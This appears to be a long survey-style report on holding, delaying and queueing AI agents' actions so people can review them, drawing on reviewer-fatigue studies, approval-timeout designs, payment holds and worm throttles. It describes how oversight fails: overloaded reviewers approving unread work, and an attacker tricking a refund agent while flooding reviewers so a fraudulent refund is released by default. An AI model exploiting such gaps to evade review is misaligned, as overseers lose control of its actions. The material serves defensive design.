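
### Whether more time improves judgement

Patent examiners offer some of the best evidence that review effort matters. Naito cites research on promotions that give examiners less time for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A promotion may change other parts of the job too, but the finding suggests that the same person reviews less reliably with less time per case.

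Those examiners had less time to work on each case. A limiter that delays an action gives the reviewer a longer window, but the reviewer may spend none of it on the action. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, 11,429 in all. The median time between an agent submitting a change and the person's review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

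Over the same seven months, the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and a person can read carefully without commenting. But in their data, a much longer review window coincided with less visible effort. The code probably spent most of the extra hours waiting in a queue.

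These findings don't show whether a forced pause before approval would improve judgement. An experiment could test this by making reviewers wait different lengths of time before they can approve wrong refunds, and counting how many they approve. A useful measure is overreliance, which *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) defines as how often people give the same answer as an AI when that answer is wrong or not the best. In that paper's experiment, people chose medicines with the help of an AI that recommended the best one 60% of the time.

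Reviewers in such an experiment would also have to make enough decisions to get tired. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about agents' actions. That may be enough to compare ways of displaying information, which was the study's purpose, but it is far fewer than the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers missed nearly everything.

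### Releasing work when the reviewer has rested

Delay can do more than move work if a rest makes the reviewer faster. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, model a human operator, such as someone who supervises drones, whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. A number *x* between 0 and 1 records this recent workload. It changes at these rates, where τ sets how quickly past work fades:

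- (1 − *x*)/τ while the operator is working
- −*x*/τ while the operator is resting

The time an operator needs for a task depends on *x*, a measure of how busy the operator has recently been. It may be long when the operator has been idle, shorter at a moderate workload, and long again when the operator has had no rest. Savla and Frazzoli's policy holds the next task until *x* is at or below a threshold, and never drops a task. They prove that with the right threshold, no other way of timing the tasks can handle a higher arrival rate without the backlog growing indefinitely.

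For tasks that are short compared with τ, an operator can sustain a rate of roughly *x* divided by the time per task at that *x*. Suppose a refund reviewer who never rests slows down to two minutes per refund, or 30 an hour. If the same reviewer takes only 72 seconds per refund when busy three quarters of the time, they complete 37.5 refunds in an hour with 15 minutes of breaks, which is 25% more than without breaks.

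In the capacity condition, the volume stays the same but the effort per refund falls. A token bucket wouldn't time these breaks well, because it counts refunds and tokens but doesn't record how busy the reviewer has been. The retailer would need a separate control between the holding queue and the reviewer, or scheduled breaks.

The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, and it covers only speed, not mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Savla and Frazzoli had seen the expected relation between workload and speed. Their later article, *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* (2012), adds what they call preliminary evidence that the approach suits human operators. A separate test would be needed to find out whether rested reviewers also catch more wrong actions by AI agents.

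### Twice the code and no larger share reversed

At one software company, overloaded review did not soon lead to visible failures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there after the technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

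The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra work by approving it.

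Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Reversals per developer grew, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. Automatic review may partly explain this, since its coverage grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Many of the changes that people no longer read closely may also have been fine. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on incidents, and some faults take months to cause trouble.

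The decline in human review may not be as general as this case suggests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for much of the gap.

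The company's experience is encouraging for a retailer because it shows that a large increase in volume needn't cause an equal increase in harm if software checks most of the actions. But developers have every reason to reverse a bad change when they find one, whereas a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to report it. The number of reversed refunds could therefore stay flat while the losses grew.

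## When a held action gets reviewed before it is released

Suppose the retailer chooses the limiter with 20 bucket tokens and 100 places in its holding queue, and someone switches off the agent when the ten-minute burst ends. By then the limiter has let through about 25 refunds, and the 100 in the queue will go out over the next 3 hours and 20 minutes. One reviewer can check them all in two and a half hours, so there is enough time. Whether the reviewer uses that time depends on what they can see and do while the refunds wait, and on what the system does with refunds that nobody has decided on.

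### What a reviewer needs while an action waits

Unlike nginx's limiter, some products made for AI agents can put whatever exceeds the limit in a review queue. Sluice's *Rate Limiting* describes a limiter for email that agents send, with a default limit of 100 messages an hour. The operator chooses whether it blocks excess messages, queues them for review, or sends them and raises an alert. A blocked message gets a temporary error, and the agent can try again later.

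A review queue is useful only if someone knows a request is waiting. HiveMQ, a software company whose agents can monitor and adjust factory equipment, shows each request for approval in a banner on the agent's page. Notifications are optional, according to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*. Without one, a reviewer who doesn't have that page open may not see the request.

The wording of the request also has to make clear to the reviewer what the action would do. In one of HiveMQ's examples, the agent waits for a reply before changing a quality threshold, but it tells the reviewer that it "adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate. A reviewer could easily think the change had already happened and that there was no hurry to answer.

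The reviewer needs a way to stop the action. Cancelling 100 refunds one at a time would take hours, but a reviewer who finds three wrong ones in a row could freeze the whole queue within minutes. Freezing the queue is better than cancelling every refund because some customers are owed their money.

Finally, the wait has to be long enough:

wait > time to notice + time to decide

The first held refund goes out after two minutes. Checking it takes 90 seconds, so the reviewer has 30 seconds to notice it. The 30th goes out after an hour, which leaves 58½ minutes to notice it. If the reviewer is in a meeting and comes back an hour after the burst, 30 refunds have gone out and 70 are still held.

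The reviewer can stop more of those 70 refunds if each one keeps the release time it received when it joined the queue. In a plain traffic shaper, each new bucket token releases whichever refund is next, so cancelling one refund brings the others forward. If all 70 are wrong, the reviewer cancels 40 over the next hour and the limiter pays the other 30. With fixed release times, cancelling a refund doesn't bring the others forward. Releases are two minutes apart and each check takes 90 seconds, so a reviewer who works in order of release stays ahead and can cancel all 70.

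### Three release rules

If nobody has decided on a held refund, the retailer can release it on schedule (default-allow), hold it until someone approves it, or cancel it after a deadline (default-deny). A plain traffic shaper releases held requests on schedule because it has no step at which a person decides.

The table shows each rule applied to the 100 held refunds, assuming that their release times stay the same and the cancellation deadline is two hours.

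| Release rule | If nobody looks | If the reviewer starts after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | all 100 paid within 3 hours 20 minutes | 30 paid unchecked, 70 checked |
| Hold until approved | all 100 still waiting | all 100 checked, the last after 3½ hours |
| Cancel after two hours | all 100 cancelled | 40 checked, 60 cancelled unchecked |

Under default-allow, someone can get a harmful action released by keeping the reviewer busy. A customer who has found a way to trick the agent could send in many harmless complaints and wait for the fraudulent refund to go out on schedule. Under default-deny, the same complaints would cancel other customers' valid refunds, which is also harmful, but those customers can ask again if someone tells them what happened.

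Holding refunds until a reviewer approves them avoids both mistakes, but the refunds can wait indefinitely. The queue also stays full, so the limiter refuses every new excess refund until the reviewer clears some old ones.

HiveMQ lets operators choose what an agent does when nobody answers an approval request in time. The agent can continue as if someone had approved the action, skip it for now, or cancel it. By default, it continues after five minutes. HiveMQ recommends cancellation for high-impact actions such as deleting records, so operators should set that explicitly for those actions.

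Where regulations call for a recorded human decision, HiveMQ also suggests cancelling the action if the review times out, because the record then contains a refusal. But that refusal is automatic, so an auditor checking whether people are reviewing the agent's actions would need to count time-outs separately from human decisions.

Default-deny is safe only if doing nothing is safe. In another HiveMQ example, an agent asks permission to stop a production line after failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. For an emergency stop, stopping by default would usually be safer, since a person can restart the line. A retailer would face the same choice if its agent could suspend a customer account that a thief seemed to be using.

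### Comparing the wait with the reversibility window

A deadline is useful only if reviewers can usually meet it. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a way to check this as part of a design for software that enforces rules on agents while they run. In this design, hard rules block an action, soft rules allow it with a penalty or slow down later actions, and escalation rules pass it to a person.

For escalation rules, Besanson uses the Erlang C formula to estimate the average wait for a reviewer and compares it with the reversibility window. If the wait is longer than the window, review comes too late, and the operator has to add reviewers or block the action outright. Besanson also suggests tightening the rule to escalate earlier, but notes elsewhere that a tighter rule sends reviewers more cases, which would lengthen the wait.

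The design requires denying any escalated action that no reviewer handles in time. Besanson argues that allowing these actions by default would disable the rule whenever reviewers are overloaded, which may be when it is needed most.

In the worked example, an agent buys supplies for a company. If it tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, the system holds the order for up to ten minutes and sends it to the purchasing managers. A manager can approve, change or refuse it. If nobody decides in time, the system denies the order. In Besanson's pseudocode, a manager's refusal lets the agent plan something else, while a time-out ends its run so that it can't keep resubmitting the same order every ten minutes until a careless manager approves it.

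The share of actions that miss the deadline is a better test of a review window than the average wait. At 38 refunds an hour, refunds wait just under half an hour for review on average, so a half-hour window would pass a test based on the average even though about 35% of refunds wait longer than that. The share would be somewhat lower under default-deny, because cancelled refunds leave the queue, but the retailer would still cancel many refunds that nobody had looked at.

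The comparison also leaves out the time the check itself takes. Besanson's simulation assumes two operators who average six minutes per case. If checking times vary as the queueing model assumes, 19% of checks take longer than ten minutes, and that share of the large orders would time out even if a manager started on each one immediately.

How long an action can wait is also different from how long someone can undo it. The reversibility window starts when an action takes effect. A held order has not taken effect, so the hold can last as long as the purchase can wait. Besanson uses ten minutes for both, but they can be very different. Suppose the retailer can recall a refund free of charge until its bank processes the day's payments at 6 p.m., while most customers can wait a few days for their money.

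In that case, the reviewer should start with the 25 refunds already paid out under the limit, which take about 40 minutes to check and can't be recalled after 6 p.m. If the retailer holds the other 100 until someone approves them, they can wait until the next morning. Under default-allow, the held refunds will also go out unless someone stops them, so it is less clear which to check first.

### What the simulated purchases show

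Besanson tested the design in 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each. Orders of €50,000 or more needed approval, first-time suppliers needed review, and total spending over any 24 hours was supposed to stay below €475,000. The simulated agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which conflicted with all three rules.

The main result is that SARC reduced how often spending was over the limit, a soft rule, by 89.5%. Spending was over the limit an average of 937.1 times per run under a comparison system that checked the other two rules before each order, and 98.8 times under SARC, which slowed down later orders once spending crossed the limit. Both systems stopped every large order that lacked approval, while a system that only audited orders afterwards let through about 27 per run.

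However, the comparison system had no throttle, and Besanson points out that adding the same one would probably produce a similar reduction. The 89.5% therefore measures the difference between throttling and not throttling, under a limit that the simulated company would otherwise have exceeded on almost every order. The reported results also omit how much useful purchasing the throttle delayed.

A synthetic test like this can show that the software follows its rules and how much extra work the rules create. SARC sent people about 160 cases per run, compared with 134 under the other system, so its users would need to plan for about 20% more review. The test had no real managers, so it can't show whether they would notice the requests, answer within ten minutes or make good decisions.

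### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Besanson presents default-deny as a way to carry out Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. A person must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A holding queue with a cancel button could help people do this.

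The passages Besanson quotes don't set a review time or specify what should happen to a request that nobody answers. Besanson interprets the word "effectively" as requiring denial. That is reasonable, since oversight that lapses whenever reviewers are busy is hardly effective, but lawyers disagree about how to turn the article into technical rules. Besanson also says that following the design doesn't prove legal compliance.

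The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, but left the oversight requirement unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Annex III uses include hiring, education and access to essential services, so an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside them.

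### A 24-hour hold on blockchain transfers

Holds of this kind already exist outside AI. Wormhole is a network for moving digital assets between blockchains, which are shared ledgers that record who owns what. Wormhole's *Core Security Assumptions* explains that 19 companies called Guardians check the transfers, and at least 13 of them must sign each one. Wormhole added a limiter called the Governor because a software flaw could let a thief take a great deal of money very quickly.

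The design document *Governor* describes two kinds of hold. Any transfer above a certain size waits 24 hours, regardless of how much else has been transferred that day. Smaller transfers go through at once until their total value over the past 24 hours reaches a limit. Any excess waits until there is room under the limit or until 24 hours have passed. The first hold catches a single large transfer on a day with little other activity, which a token bucket misses.

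While a transfer waits, each Guardian can examine it with its own fraud checks and delete it from its own queue. If seven Guardians delete it, only 12 can still sign, one fewer than required, so the transfer can't go through. Thirteen Guardians together can release a transfer early. Otherwise, the Governor releases it automatically after 24 hours.

This is default-allow, but it is less risky than it would be for the retailer because nineteen separate companies are watching and a full day gives each of them some working hours. Seven of them must still act to stop a transfer, so a theft that only six recognise in time would go through.

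The Governor also shows how ordinary traffic can fill a holding queue. Wormhole (2024) reported that several blockchains were often close to their limits, which delayed and frustrated some users. Many of these users were moving the same assets back and forth for legitimate trading. The Governor also isn't designed to stop one user from deliberately using up the limit and delaying everyone else.

Wormhole addressed this by counting the net flow of certain widely used assets, so that money coming in offsets money going out. In a test on past transfers, net flows were much lower than outflows alone. The change reduced delays without raising the limit, and it should also have left the Guardians fewer harmless transfers to review. A retailer could similarly stop counting refunds for goods already back at its warehouse.

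The published accounts describe what Guardians can do during the 24 hours, but not how many transfers they have examined or deleted, or whether they have stopped a theft this way. The Governor is therefore good evidence that a limiter with a review window can handle valuable transactions, but weak evidence about how people use the window.

Wormhole has a separate toolkit for companies that issue their own digital tokens. When a transfer exceeds the sending limit, the sender can either let it fail and try again later or put it in a queue. A queued transfer goes through only if the sender comes back after the wait, 24 hours by default, to complete it. This would help with refunds that become unnecessary during the wait, because a refund would be paid only if someone still wanted it. But a faulty agent would probably confirm its own mistakes, so the retailer would have to ask the customer or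 an employee instead.

### Suspicious bank payments in the UK

Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment if they suspect that a criminal has tricked the customer into making it. A bank can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, but it must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the first. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains these rules and warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily a suspicious one.

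The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must tell the customer about the hold and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful or the bank suspects the customer of involvement. Once it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money immediately, without waiting for the four days to end.

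This kind of delay gives a reviewer time to get to the case and also lets the bank obtain information it didn't have when the order arrived. The retailer could also use a hold to ask the customer for a photograph of the damaged goods or wait for the parcel to come back. A reviewer with that information may decide faster and more accurately than one who looks at the refund as soon as the agent requests it.

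It also helps that the time limit counts business days. A bank that receives an order on a Friday can normally hold it until the following Thursday. If the refund burst happened at 6 p.m. and the limiter released refunds around the clock, all 100 would be released by 9:30 p.m., long before the office opened. If the clock ran only during the reviewer's working hours, all of them would still be held in the morning.

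The FCA's rule also requires the bank to make a decision, unlike default-allow or default-deny. By the end of the fourth day, the bank must either make the payment or refuse it under the ordinary refusal rules, which the new law left unchanged. Some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious by then but had found no further evidence. The FCA referred them to those ordinary rules, so the extra time doesn't always settle the matter.

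Firms also told the FCA that delaying a payment can be better than refusing it. A customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank, while a delay gives the first bank time to talk them out of it. The FCA confirmed that banks are allowed to delay payments for this purpose. An AI agent may similarly look for another tool after a refusal, but waiting alone is unlikely to correct a faulty agent in the way that a conversation can change a customer's mind.

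There is little evidence on how well the holds work. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assessed related UK policies, mainly a requirement that banks reimburse victims of these scams, and estimated that losses fell by £73 million a year. It did not evaluate the law on delays, and banks had also introduced more warnings, checks and questions, so the figure doesn't measure how much the holds contributed.

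Banks told Frontier Economics that they were pausing and freezing more payments, but they didn't provide comparable figures on how often they held payments or how many of those were legitimate. One firm reported that it held more payments at first, but later resolved cases faster and stopped fewer genuine payments. This is encouraging, but it is one firm's account of its own work.

The table compares the deadlines in these systems.

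| Held action | Longest wait | If nobody has decided by then |
|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ, built-in setting | 5 minutes | the agent carries it out |
| Besanson, large purchase order | 10 minutes | the system denies it |
| Wormhole, transfer held by the Governor | 24 hours | the Governor releases it |
| FCA, suspicious payment | four business days | the bank must pay or refuse |

### What holding costs

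Holds mostly harm people whose requests were legitimate. Banks told Frontier Economics they were particularly worried about business customers, since a stopped payment can disrupt wages, supplies or a property purchase. UK law makes the bank pay any interest and charges that a customer directly incurs because of a hold, even if the bank eventually refuses the payment. The bank doesn't have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment. This rule gives banks a reason to keep holds short, and a retailer could give itself a similar reason by paying customers a small credit for late refunds.

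A hold's value depends on the share of held actions that are wrong. Suppose a three-hour hold costs the retailer $3 in goodwill for each valid refund, a wrong refund costs $50, and the reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones. Leaving out the reviewer's pay, the hold saves money if more than about 6% of the held refunds are wrong. A faulty burst would easily exceed that share, but a product recall would not, because nearly all the refunds are justified.

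Facts can also change during the wait. Respondents to the FCA's consultation described a shop that receives no money, assumes the customer has cancelled and doesn't send the goods. When the bank releases the payment days later, the customer has paid for something the shop doesn't intend to deliver, even though the bank's decision about fraud was correct.

An approval can go out of date in the same way. In Besanson's pseudocode, the system checks its hard rules before sending an order to a manager. It repeats those checks if the manager changes the order, but not if the manager approves it unchanged. If the company barred a supplier during the wait, an order to that supplier could still go through unless the purchasing tool had its own check. This is more likely to happen during a hold of several days than during one of ten minutes. The payment system's final check of the order is therefore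 needed even for refunds that a reviewer has approved.

Backlogs also tempt people to approve everything at once. HiveMQ warns that requests pile up if the time allowed for an answer is longer than the interval between the agent's runs. It suggests running the agent less often or asking for approval only when the agent's confidence is low. The second suggestion might not help with the refund fault, because an agent can be confident even when it is wrong.

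A reviewer who arrives to find 160 refunds from the night before could clear them in seconds with an "approve all" button. The retailer would then have delayed every customer overnight without checking any of the refunds. Without the button, the reviewer would need four hours to go through them and might approve the later ones after barely looking at them, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done after 50 or more requests.

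If the retailer has to allow bulk approval, it can require a random check first. Suppose ten of 100 held refunds are wrong. Checking 20 at random takes half an hour and has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten, which would be a reason to check the rest. If only one refund is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20%, so the retailer should have someone approve unusually large refunds individually.

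## Experiments with delay as a response to suspicious programs

Most of these holds are useful only if a person acts in time. In the early 2000s, some computer attacks spread too fast for people to respond. In early 2003, for example, a program called SQL Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 computers in 30 minutes. Computer security researchers therefore built systems that delay suspicious activity automatically and tested them on real attacks.

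### A delay queue for new connections

SQL Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A worm has to contact many new machines to spread quickly, while an uninfected computer mostly contacts the same few, such as its mail server. In *Throttling Viruses*, Williamson (2002) therefore proposed limiting only a computer's connections to new machines.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a working version built at HP's research laboratory in Bristol. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines, called the working set, and handles each request for a connection as follows:

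1. If the destination is in the working set, the connection goes ahead immediately.
2. If the destination is new and the working set has room, the throttle adds it to the set and the connection goes ahead immediately.
3. If the destination is new and the working set is full, the request joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request in the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest member of the working set.
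5. If the queue is empty and the working set is full, the throttle removes the set's oldest member, which makes room for one new destination.
6. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

Once the working set first fills, these rules amount to a token bucket for new destinations, with *b* = 1 and *r* = 1 per second, and a queue that holds up to 100 requests. The throttle treats a full queue as evidence of a worm and stops everything, whereas an ordinary limiter refuses only the requests that don't fit.

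Twycross and Williamson chose to delay connections instead of dropping them because their idea of normal behaviour was approximate. A harmless program may sometimes contact several new machines at once. If the throttle dropped those connections, the program might fail, but a delay of a second or two often goes unnoticed. In normal use, the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests, so a queue of 100 strongly suggested a problem.

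In an interview with ITBusiness.ca, Williamson said that nobody wants anti-virus software to turn off the payroll system. He wanted computers to contain a problem automatically and leave the final decisions to a person. After limiting the damage, the throttle would display an alert naming the suspicious process so that a person could decide what to do about it.

### Tests on real and artificial worms

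Twycross and Williamson first infected one computer at a time and measured how long the queue took to reach 100. They used the real worm Nimda, which had spread widely in 2001, and a harmless test worm whose speed they could adjust. They also report a result for SQL Slammer, using a version of the throttle for a different network protocol.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until stopped | Connections let through |
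|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| SQL Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The slower tests agree with simple arithmetic. With 20 attempts and one release a second, the queue grows by 19 a second and should reach 100 after about 5.3 seconds. But at 200 attempts a second, the queue should reach 100 in half a second, which is 25 times the measured time. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The test worm may have sent its attempts in bursts instead of evenly.

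Nimda's speed is also uncertain. The paper's table gives 120 attempts a second and its text about 200, while Williamson told ITBusiness.ca it was around 400. At a steady rate, filling the queue in 0.25 seconds would take about 400 attempts a second. But the queue would fill in less than a second at any of the three speeds.

In a larger test, the researchers released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable computers and repeated the experiment ten times for each level of protection. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes on average to infect all 16. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With three quarters protected, the worm infected only about half of the machines in the same period and still hadn't infected all of them after 70 minutes. With every machine protected, it couldn't spread.

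Partial protection did so little because the throttle stops a computer from spreading a worm but not from catching one, so the unprotected machines could still infect all the others. The worm's network traffic fell more steadily, by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had the throttle and by more than half when half did.

There is less evidence about how the throttle affects ordinary users. Several researchers ran it on their own machines and reported no problems. A larger trial, at a gateway shared by many users, was still under way and had shown no noticeable slowdown. The researchers also replayed traffic recorded on HP's internal network through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the simulator flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. These were preliminary results from the company that developed the throttle, and the paper doesn't report how many people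 took part or how long the delayed connections waited.

### Slowing a program as its behaviour becomes more unusual

The throttle applies the same limit to every program. Somayaji and Forrest had earlier built pH, a system that compares each program with its own past behaviour (*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, 2000). The name is short for "process homeostasis", after the way living bodies keep their internal conditions stable.

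pH monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. For each program, it records which calls normally come before which others within a window of six calls. If a call follows an earlier one in a way that isn't in the record, pH counts it as an anomaly. The delay depends on *n*, the number of anomalies among the last 128 calls:

delay per call = 2ⁿ × delay factor, for n of at least 1

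In the experiments, the delay factor was 0.04 seconds, so one recent anomaly delays each call by 0.08 seconds, four by 0.64 seconds, ten by 41 seconds, and 18 by almost three hours. pH delays normal calls too, until the anomalies are no longer among the last 128 calls. A single false alarm thus delays a program by about ten seconds in total, while a long run of anomalies in effect shuts it down, without pH having to classify the program as hostile at any particular moment.

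pH can also refuse a system call named `execve`, which replaces the running program with another one. Attackers often use it to open a shell, where they can type commands. Somayaji and Forrest tested both responses against three attacks, each of which would have given the attacker full control of the computer.

| Attack | Delay alone | Refusing `execve` |
|---|---|---|
| Secret password hidden in a remote-login program | attacker got in, but over a much slower connection | stopped |
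| Memory overflow in the same login program | attacker got a shell, with each call delayed by 0.64 seconds | stopped |
| Linux flaw exploited through a mail program | effectively stopped by delays of at least two hours | no effect |

Neither response stopped all three attacks. The two attacks on the login program caused only five and four anomalies, so the delays stayed short. The attack through the mail program caused 47 in one process alone. Refusing `execve` didn't stop that attack because the mail program left a privileged copy of the shell on the disk for the attacker to run later, rather than opening the shell itself. Somayaji and Forrest also suggest automatically ending any process that pH has delayed for 30 minutes or more, in case an attacker is willing to wait.

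The length of the delay depended on how many unusual steps an attack took, although all three could do the same damage. A rule like this would hardly slow an AI agent that does great harm in one or two ordinary-looking steps.

### When a short delay isn't harmless

Somayaji and Forrest ran pH on their own computers to find out what it was like to use. Simple system programs settled into a stable pattern after a day or two and caused few false alarms. Large programs such as web browsers behaved so variably that pH never established what was normal for them and therefore never delayed them. pH at first slowed a desktop clock and a battery monitor because their behaviour changed when the user moved windows.

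The worst false alarms affected the program that controls the display. When pH delayed it, the user's whole session could freeze, because every other program on the screen depended on it. Similarly, a retailer that slows down the payment tool shared by all its agents holds up everyone's refunds, whereas delaying a single refund inconveniences one customer.

The users had to correct some false alarms by telling pH to accept the new behaviour. This review takes effort, and a user might accept an attack as normal. The same could happen without a user, because pH updated its records automatically. Somayaji and Forrest add that an attacker could provoke unusual behaviour in a harmless program so that pH would slow it down.

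No reviewer examined the delayed calls or connections in either system. Somayaji and Forrest wanted to reduce the work of administrators, who otherwise had to investigate almost every anomaly. They note that a delay would give pH time for a slower, more thorough analysis, but they had not added that analysis. The experiments support using delay when a detector is often wrong, but they don't show that a person would use the extra time well.

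### Queue length as an alarm for refunds

The retailer can use the throttle's worm alarm to detect a burst of refunds. The refund burst runs at 120 times the permitted rate, the same ratio as Nimda at the speed in the table. With a bucket of 20 and a queue of 100, the queue fills after about two minutes, when the limiter has let 21 refunds through. At that point the system can stop the agent, freeze the queue and call a person.

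Stopping the agent at two minutes prevents only one more refund than having a reviewer switch it off after four and a half minutes. But the reviewer can act that quickly only if they are at work and happen to start with the faulty refunds, while the alarm also works at night. Freezing the queue matters more than stopping the agent two and a half minutes sooner, because the 100 held refunds would otherwise still go out.

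A slower fault does more damage before the queue fills. If refunds arrive at a steady rate *a* and none leave the queue except by being paid, the number paid before the alarm is:

b + r × (b + q) / (a − r)

| Refunds requested per hour | Time until the queue is full | Paid by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 2 minutes | 21 |
| 300 | 27 minutes | 33 |
| 60 | 4 hours | 140 |
| 40 | 12 hours | 380 |
| 30 or fewer | never | all of them |

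The virus throttle has the same weakness, because a worm that contacts one new machine a second never builds up a queue and can still try 86,400 machines a day. A single very large refund won't set off the alarm either.

HP's patent for the throttle, *Propagation of viruses through an information technology network* (Williamson, Griffin and Norman, 2008), suggests a faster signal, an alert that depends on how fast the queue grows instead of how long it is. Once the bucket is empty, the product recall's 100 justified refunds an hour add just over one refund a minute to the queue, while the fault adds about 60 a minute. An alert set at ten additions within a minute would not go off during the recall, but would go off about 30 seconds into the fault, when 20 refunds have gone out.

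Queue length would also distinguish these two cases, because the recall leaves only about 50 refunds waiting after an hour. A recall twice as large would set off the alarm after about 42 minutes, even though every refund was justified. If the alarm freezes the queue, those customers wait until someone investigates. If it cancels everything in the queue, they lose their refunds because of a false alarm, the kind of harm Twycross and Williamson used delay to avoid.

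The alarm also depends on how the agent's software handles waiting. If the agent waits for each refund before starting the next, the queue never fills, so a fault can continue for days without an alert. The virus throttle counts repeated attempts separately. If a retailer copied this rule and its software resubmitted refunds that were still waiting, a few dozen valid refunds could trigger the alarm. Counting each idempotency key once would prevent that.

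### Later systems that slow down suspects

HP also built virus throttling into some of its network switches, but without the delay queue. According to *Configuring the Per-Port Filtering Mode*, a page from the switch manual, the "throttle" setting blocks a suspect computer's routed traffic for up to two minutes, then blocks it again if the suspicious behaviour continues. A customer who chose this setting because of the published experiments would get repeated refusals instead of a delay.

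In *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004) tried to reduce false alarms by limiting new connections with a system of credits. They reported far fewer unnecessary limits than with earlier methods. Williamson, in *Design, Implementation and Test of an Email Virus Throttle*, applied the original idea to email and tested it on real viruses.

pH had a slower revival. Findlay (2020), in *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF*, rebuilt its detection method with modern Linux tools, under Somayaji's supervision. The original had required changes deep inside the operating system, which made it unsafe for everyday use. The new version could detect anomalies, but Findlay left the delays for future work.

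Slowing down suspicious programs has remained useful against attacks that need time. *LEASH* (2021) gives suspicious threads (separately scheduled parts of a program) less processor time, which hampers attacks that infer secrets from thousands of tiny timing measurements. In one test, the system also flagged a harmless file-compression program, which got its normal share back once its readings fell below the threshold. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) justifies its countermeasures against similar attacks on the same grounds, since a wrongly suspected program runs more slowly but doesn't crash. *Valkyrie* (Singh and Rebeiro, 2025) also starts from the damage that false alarms do to legitimate work.

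Delay works less well if the harm begins before detection. In *GuardFS*, von der Assen, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a file system that can delay, mislead or track programs that appear to be ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. The defences greatly reduced data loss but could not prevent it entirely. Stronger protection also tended to use more computing resources or make the system less convenient. The paper cites an estimate that a person may need up to 30 minutes to investigate one false alert, 20 times as long as the retailer's reviewer spends on a refund.

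### Holding an AI agent's unusual actions

The closest recent test on AI agents comes from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which holds a suspicious action and asks the agent to reconsider. It is designed mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. RATION blocks any action that breaks a rule taken from the user's request, such as sending an email to the wrong person, or that uses a tool outside the list for that kind of task.

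RATION also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact someone else, and the text tokens used. Each count has a threshold based on earlier runs of similar tasks, normally set so that 95% of harmless runs stay within it. Some harmless runs will still exceed a threshold, which is one reason the response is mild: RATION holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider, but doesn't forbid the action.

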